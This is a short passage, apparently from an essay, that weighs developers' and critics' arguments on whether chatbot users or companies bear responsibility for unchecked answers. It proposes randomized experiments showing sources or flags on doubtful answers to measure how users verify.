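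The developers' argument is strongest when users can easily check an answer and know that they should, and weaker when the developer has made checking harder than necessary. For example, a company that tells users to verify medical answers but doesn't link to a source could have made that work much easier. The critics' argument also has limits. A fluent style makes a chatbot easier to use, so it is not evidence of intent to mislead, and some people would skip the check however well a company designed the product.

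Much of this dispute can be measured. A developer could randomly show some users sources or flags on doubtful answers, then compare how often each group opened a source and how often it accepted a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking verification in this way, and comparing how often people rely on answers with how often the answers are correct. The developers' case would be stronger if better design made little difference. But if it prevented many errors with little inconvenience, a company that left it out could hardly blame its users for not checking.
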